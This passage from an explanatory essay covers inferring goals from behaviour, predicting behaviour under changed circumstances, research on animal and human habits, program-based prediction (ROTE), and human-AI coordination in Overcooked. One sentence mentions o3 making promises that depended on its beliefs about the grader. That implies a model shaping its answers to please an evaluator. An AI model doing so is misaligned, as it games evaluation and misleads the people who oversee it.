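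An observer can test some of these alternatives by swapping the cheese or feeding the mouse first. But for every goal that fits the results so far, there is a more specific goal that fits them too.

Looking inside the system may not help either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained two kinds of classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Neither did better than chance. They take this as a sign that goals are not directly encoded in a network, since many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. The experiment is weak evidence for such a broad claim. It shows that these classifiers couldn't read the task from raw weights, but an observer could probably have identified it by running each network on a few examples.

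Their view resembles that of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that attributing beliefs and goals is a way of predicting systems too complicated to predict from their physics or design. Several attributions can then be equally valid if each predicts well. The opposing view is that a goal is an internal state that causes the action. Both views are compatible with the finding that o3's promises depended on its beliefs about the grader, but they differ on whether "it wants to please the grader" describes a further fact about the model or is a convenient summary of how it responds.

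In some programs, the goal and the planner are clearly separate parts. A traditional chess engine has one piece of code that scores positions and another that searches through moves, and a programmer can rewrite the scoring without changing the search. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which only limits what an observer can learn from the policy. Brains and language models have no such obvious division, so Rajcic and Søgaard's position is more plausible for them. Even for these systems, Rajcic and Søgaard accept that goals can be useful heuristics. To judge whether an AI system is safe, they would rather observe it in realistic simulations with other agents, where an observer can see how persistently it behaves in a certain way without first deciding what its goals are.

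## Predicting behaviour when circumstances change

An observer who can't determine the walker's goal may still need to predict what the walker will do when the streets change. Suppose road works again send everyone who turns left to the square, and a passage also opens off the right-hand street. After turning right, a walker who wants the café can now reach it with probability 0.9, and one who wants the library can still reach it with probability 0.8.

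The observer can use the old record to predict behaviour on the new streets in two ways. In *policy transfer*, the observer keeps the cloned policy and updates only the world model. In *goal transfer*, the observer keeps the inferred goals and the choice rule, and plans again with the new map.

Policy transfer still predicts a right turn on 30 per cent of mornings. The prediction from goal transfer depends on how the observer explained the old record, since several explanations fitted it equally well:

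| What the observer carries over | Right turns after the change |
|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 30% |
| Café on 77% of mornings, β = 2 | 85% |
| Café on 71% of mornings, β = 4 | 97% |
| Café every morning, β = 0.94 | 70% |
| Café on 19% of mornings, β = −2 | 16% |

In the second row, for example, the right turn is now worth 0.9 to a café-seeker and the left turn is worth 0, so the Boltzmann rule gives the right turn a probability of 0.86. For a library-seeker, the probability of a right turn is 0.83, and the weighted average of the two is 0.85.

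If the café and the library are the only possible goals, every positive β that fits the record predicts at least 70 per cent right turns, and every negative β predicts at most 30 per cent. An observer who assumes that the walker doesn't systematically choose the worse turn can therefore be confident that right turns will become much more common, even without knowing β exactly.

The forecasts for the café differ just as much. The model with β = 2 predicts that the walker will reach it on about 60 mornings in 100. Policy transfer predicts at most 27 and can't be more precise, because nobody in the record ever had to choose whether to take the passage.

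### What each method assumes

Policy transfer assumes that the walker's choice depends only on things that haven't changed, such as the look of the junction. This is true of a walker who hasn't heard about the road works. But each morning that walker has a 70 per cent chance of going left and finding the barrier, so the chance of still not having found it after three mornings is under 3 per cent. Policy transfer can stay accurate for much longer if the walker goes left out of habit or is a delivery robot with a fixed route.

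Goal transfer assumes that the walker knows about the change, takes it into account, and still has the same goals and the same β. People may choose less reliably in unfamiliar streets, which would lower β. If β fell from 2 to 1, the prediction would drop from 85 to 71 per cent. The goals may also change, since a walker who finds the street closed might start making coffee at home.

### How far old behaviour limits new behaviour

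The goal models in the table also assume that the observer knows what the walker believes about the new streets. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt work out what an observer can conclude without knowing the agent's world model. They make three assumptions:

- The agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility according to its own world model.
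- The agent is *grounded*, which means that its beliefs about the results of each action are correct in the old environment.
- The observer has seen the results of every action there, including the agent's utility, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The observer can rule out an action in the new environment if some other action would be better under every world model that fits the observations.

The main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments. Treatment 1 succeeds in 60 per cent of patients and treatment 0 in 40 per cent, so the system prefers treatment 1. The system then must treat people who also take a second drug, which brings their blood pressure to a level that only 40 per cent of the original patients had. Among that 40 per cent, treatment 1 always succeeded and treatment 0 succeeded half the time.

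Nobody has seen how the other 60 per cent would respond at the new blood pressure. They may differ from the first group in other ways, such as fitness, so the first group's results don't settle the matter. In the worst case a treatment fails for all of them, and in the best case it succeeds for all of them:

| Treatment | Known successes | Possible success rate with the second drug |
|---|---|---|
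| 0 | 20% of all patients | 20% to 80% |
| 1 | 40% of all patients | 40% to 100% |

Everything the system has done is therefore consistent with it believing that treatment 1 is anywhere from 40 points worse to 80 points better than treatment 0, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

In general, the observer can rule out action d* in favour of d if

P(success and z | d) > P(success and z | d*) + 1 − P(z | d*)

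where z is the condition that the change imposes on everyone. The left side is the worst case for d and the right side is the best case for d*. The more common z was before the change, the easier this is to satisfy. If 70 per cent of the original patients had already had the new blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, treatment 1 would succeed in at least 70 per cent of patients and treatment 0 in at most 65 per cent. The observer could then be sure that the system would choose treatment 1.

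Bellot and colleagues also calculate what happens when the observer knows less. The figures show the lowest advantage that each treatment might have in the system's view. The observer can rule out the other treatment only if the figure is above zero:

| Situation | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| The system's beliefs may be off by 0.1 in total variation | −0.55 | −0.88 |
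| The system pursues a substitute goal, which is met in at least 90% of successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| 90% of the new patients have this blood pressure, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something affecting blood pressure has changed, but nobody knows how | −1 | −1 |

A value of −1 means past behaviour contains no information about the choice. Observing the agent in several environments narrows the bounds, and so does knowing which variables influence which.

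These bounds are worst-case results, and they allow for every world model consistent with the data, however contrived. An observer with good reasons to think some of those models unlikely can make a useful forecast even where the bounds rule nothing out. But the bounds also assume that the agent chooses the best action under its world model, and some agents don't recalculate when circumstances change.

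### Habits

Psychologists use *outcome devaluation* to test whether an animal takes account of a change in the value of a reward. They train the animal to act for the reward, make the reward unattractive in a separate procedure, and see whether the animal still acts. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food that required no pressing. They then made some rats averse to the lever food and others averse to the second food. In a test where the lever produced nothing, the rats averse to the lever food pressed less than the others.

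No food appeared during the test, so the rats couldn't have learned from it that pressing was no longer worthwhile. They must have combined what they knew about the lever with the new value of the food, as goal transfer assumes. A model trained to imitate their earlier behaviour would have predicted no difference between the groups.

Longer training can reverse the result. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* credits Adams with discovering that overtrained rats keep pressing for a food they no longer want, a finding that many later experiments repeated. The behaviour has become a *habit*, which the situation triggers regardless of the outcome's current value.

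Whether a behaviour becomes a habit depends on more than the amount of training. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes rats that could earn food only while a 30-second tone was playing. Rats that earned food during every tone formed a habit, but those that earned it during about half of the tones still responded to devaluation after 66 sessions and more than 1,000 rewards. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to what they are doing when the reward is predictable.

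He also reports that an unexpected reward or a move to a different setting can restore goal-directed behaviour. This is a problem for policy transfer, because the change in circumstances may itself break the habit. An observer may also need both methods for the same animal. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity*, extensively trained mice kept pressing a lever after devaluation, but licked and checked for food less.

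### The dispute about human habits

Researchers have found it surprisingly hard to show that overtraining produces habits in people. Tricomi and colleagues reported that people trained for three days kept pressing a key for a snack after eating their fill of it, while people trained for one day pressed less. But *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failures to induce habits this way, and two later replications of the snack experiment also found no effect of extra training. The replication teams suggested that most of their participants had already formed a habit after one day.

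Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, propose the simpler explanation that many of these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to save for later. The researchers replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars that were worth money. They trained 107 students for one or three days, then told them that one of the two would now cost them money.

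The length of training again made no significant difference to how far the students cut back. A statistical analysis classed 40 of the 52 students who had trained for three days as adjusting strongly, compared with 31 of the 55 who had trained for one. If training produced habits, one would expect the students who trained longer to adjust less. Students also adjusted less when their pleasantness ratings of the two pictures suggested that the devaluation had worked less well. The correlation was only 0.32, and 0.20 and 0.28 in data from the two replications, so failed devaluation probably explains some of the apparent habits but not all of the variation. Someone who keeps working for a "devalued" reward may be acting out of habit or may still want the reward.

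Habits are easier to see when people have little time to respond. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* summarises an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which one group practised matching four pictures to four keys for 4,000 trials and another group for about 40. The researchers then swapped two of the keys. The first group pressed the old keys more often than the second, but only when participants had less than about 0.6 seconds to respond.

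Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, trained people for six days and then reversed the correct responses to two of four pictures. With 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to prepare, participants were right 64 per cent of the time on the reversed pictures and 89 per cent on the others. With more than 1.1 seconds, they gave the old response about 28 percentage points less often. A second group had the same training followed by devaluation. Extra time didn't reduce the number of responses to devalued pictures, but a measure that corrected for how often people responded at all fell slightly. Old responses may therefore interfere more when people have to replace one action with another than when they only have to hold back.

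This evidence favours goal transfer when people understand the change and have a few seconds to think. The cloned policy may better predict decisions made in the first half second, such as a driver's reaction in a car with unfamiliar controls.

At the junction, the observer can start with both methods and adjust the weight on each as the walker acts. Suppose the walker knows about the road works, and is equally likely to act out of habit or to replan with β = 2. The forecast for a right turn is then 58 per cent, the average of the two methods' forecasts of 30 and 85 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the forecast for the second morning rises to 71 per cent if the walker goes right on the first, and falls to 40 per cent if the walker goes left.

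### Behaviour as a program

People and machines also follow rules that apply in many places, such as "walk along the wall until you reach a corner, then turn right". Such a rule applies even in a building the agent has never entered, and it doesn't refer to what the agent wants. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, infer such rules from short records of behaviour. In their method, ROTE, a language model reads what an agent has done so far and writes many short Python programs that might explain it. ROTE then weights the programs using Bayes' rule, as inverse planning does with goals.

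Each program selects one action at every step. That action gets probability 1 − ε, and the other actions share the remaining ε, which allows for occasional departures from the rule. The forecast is a weighted average of the most probable programs' predictions.

Suppose one program for the walker is "always go left" and another is "go left if it is dry, otherwise right". The walker goes left on a dry morning, right on a wet one and left on another dry one. With ε = 0.1, this record has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081 under the first program and 0.9³ = 0.729 under the second. If the two programs were equally likely before these observations, the second now has a probability of 0.9.

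Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a small grid with walls and coloured blocks. Ten scripted agents patrolled the grid or moved blocks around, and ten people acted out the same scripts in their own way. A further test used language-model agents doing chores in a household simulator. The table gives the share of actions that each method predicted correctly, using its best version:

| Agents | ROTE | Language model asked directly | Inverse planning (AutoToM) |
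|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents, several steps ahead | 52% | 34% | 20% |
| People, several steps ahead | 33% | 18% | 16% |
| Household agents, next action | 54% | 33% | 5% |

ROTE also predicted significantly better than behaviour cloning in all three tests. To test transfer, the researchers gave each method 20 steps of a scripted agent's behaviour and then moved the agent to a new layout. ROTE kept the same programs with the same weights. It was less accurate than in the original layout but still significantly better than the other methods.

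This is good evidence that short programs can carry over where a clone fails, but it tests inverse planning less well. The grid had six actions, so 16 per cent is no better than guessing. AutoToM also scored exactly zero with two of the three language models, which suggests it wasn't working properly in this setting. The human players were told to follow scripts, which favours a method that looks for scripts.

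The researchers also asked 25 people to predict the next five actions. ROTE's overall accuracy was close to theirs, although the people saw three extra examples of each agent's behaviour. ROTE did better on repetitive routines such as "move up if possible, otherwise down", but people were much better at predicting players patrolling the grid clockwise or moving all the pink blocks to a corner. Moving the blocks has a clear goal, and people may have worked out how someone would pursue it.

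A program can contain either a plan or a fixed routine, and past behaviour may not show which is correct. "Go left if it is dry" and "if it is dry, take the quickest open route to the café" make the same predictions until the left-hand street closes. A preference for short programs would favour the first, even if the walker is in fact going to the café.

### When the user of the prediction causes the change

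Sometimes the person or machine using the prediction causes the change. A café owner may put up a sign because a model predicts that the walker will follow it, or a robot may plan its movements around how it expects a person to move. The recorded behaviour is from before the sign or the robot was there.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) studied this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it. They can easily block each other or both do the same job.

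The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and split the records in half. From each half they trained a model, or clone, to imitate the players. One clone served as a training partner for AI agents, and the other stood in for a person in the tests. Agents that had trained with copies of themselves did extremely well together but far worse with the test clone. Agents that had trained with the first clone did much better with the test clone. The same pattern appeared less strongly with real people, even though the clone predicted their actions rather poorly.

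A poor model of the other player matters more in cooperation than in competition. In one of the paper's examples, an agent in a competitive game expects its opponent to play perfectly and chooses a move that guarantees 3 points, then gets 7 because the opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, the agent expects the same of its partner and chooses a move that should earn them 8 points, but they get 1 because the partner makes a mistake.

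Carroll and colleagues also built a planner that calculated a near-optimal response to a human model. It did well when it had the exact model of its partner. When it planned with the first clone and played with the second, it could do much worse, because the two players got stuck. The human models were deterministic, to keep the computation manageable, so the planner could not allow for a partner who did something other than what the model predicted. For example, it may wait indefinitely for a partner to step aside if the model predicts that the partner is about to do so.

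When an agent plans with a learned model, the plan that looks best is also often one that the model overrates. Suppose a café owner is choosing among 10 places for a sign. Each would really bring the walker in on 50 per cent of mornings, but the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the best-looking place will have an estimate of about 65 per cent. With 1,000 places, that rises to about 82 per cent, though the walker would still come in on only 50 per cent of mornings. The record contains few situations like those in unusual plans, so the model's errors are usually larger for these plans and a thorough search will tend to pick them.

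For this reason, a high score with a cloned partner isn't enough to show that an agent will work well with people. The agent may have learned to exploit something that only the clone does. Carroll and colleagues reduced this risk by testing with a clone trained on separate games. But both clones learned from people playing with other people, so neither shows how a person would adapt to an unfamiliar machine. *BCR-DRL* (2024) still uses Carroll and colleagues' human models to evaluate new agents.

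Other researchers have tested their agents with real players. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) does so partly because people tend to adapt to their partners. In one kitchen, its 25 participants played with four agents. Only one of these scored higher than an expert human partner, and the difference was barely significant. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a partner who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. An existing agent ignored this and added onions, which made the soup worthless.

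Carroll and colleagues suggest improving the human model during training, or making it one of many partners that the agent must learn to play with. The first option requires new records of how people respond to the agent. The café's owner could collect such records on a small scale by putting up the sign for a few weeks and counting the walker's turns again.
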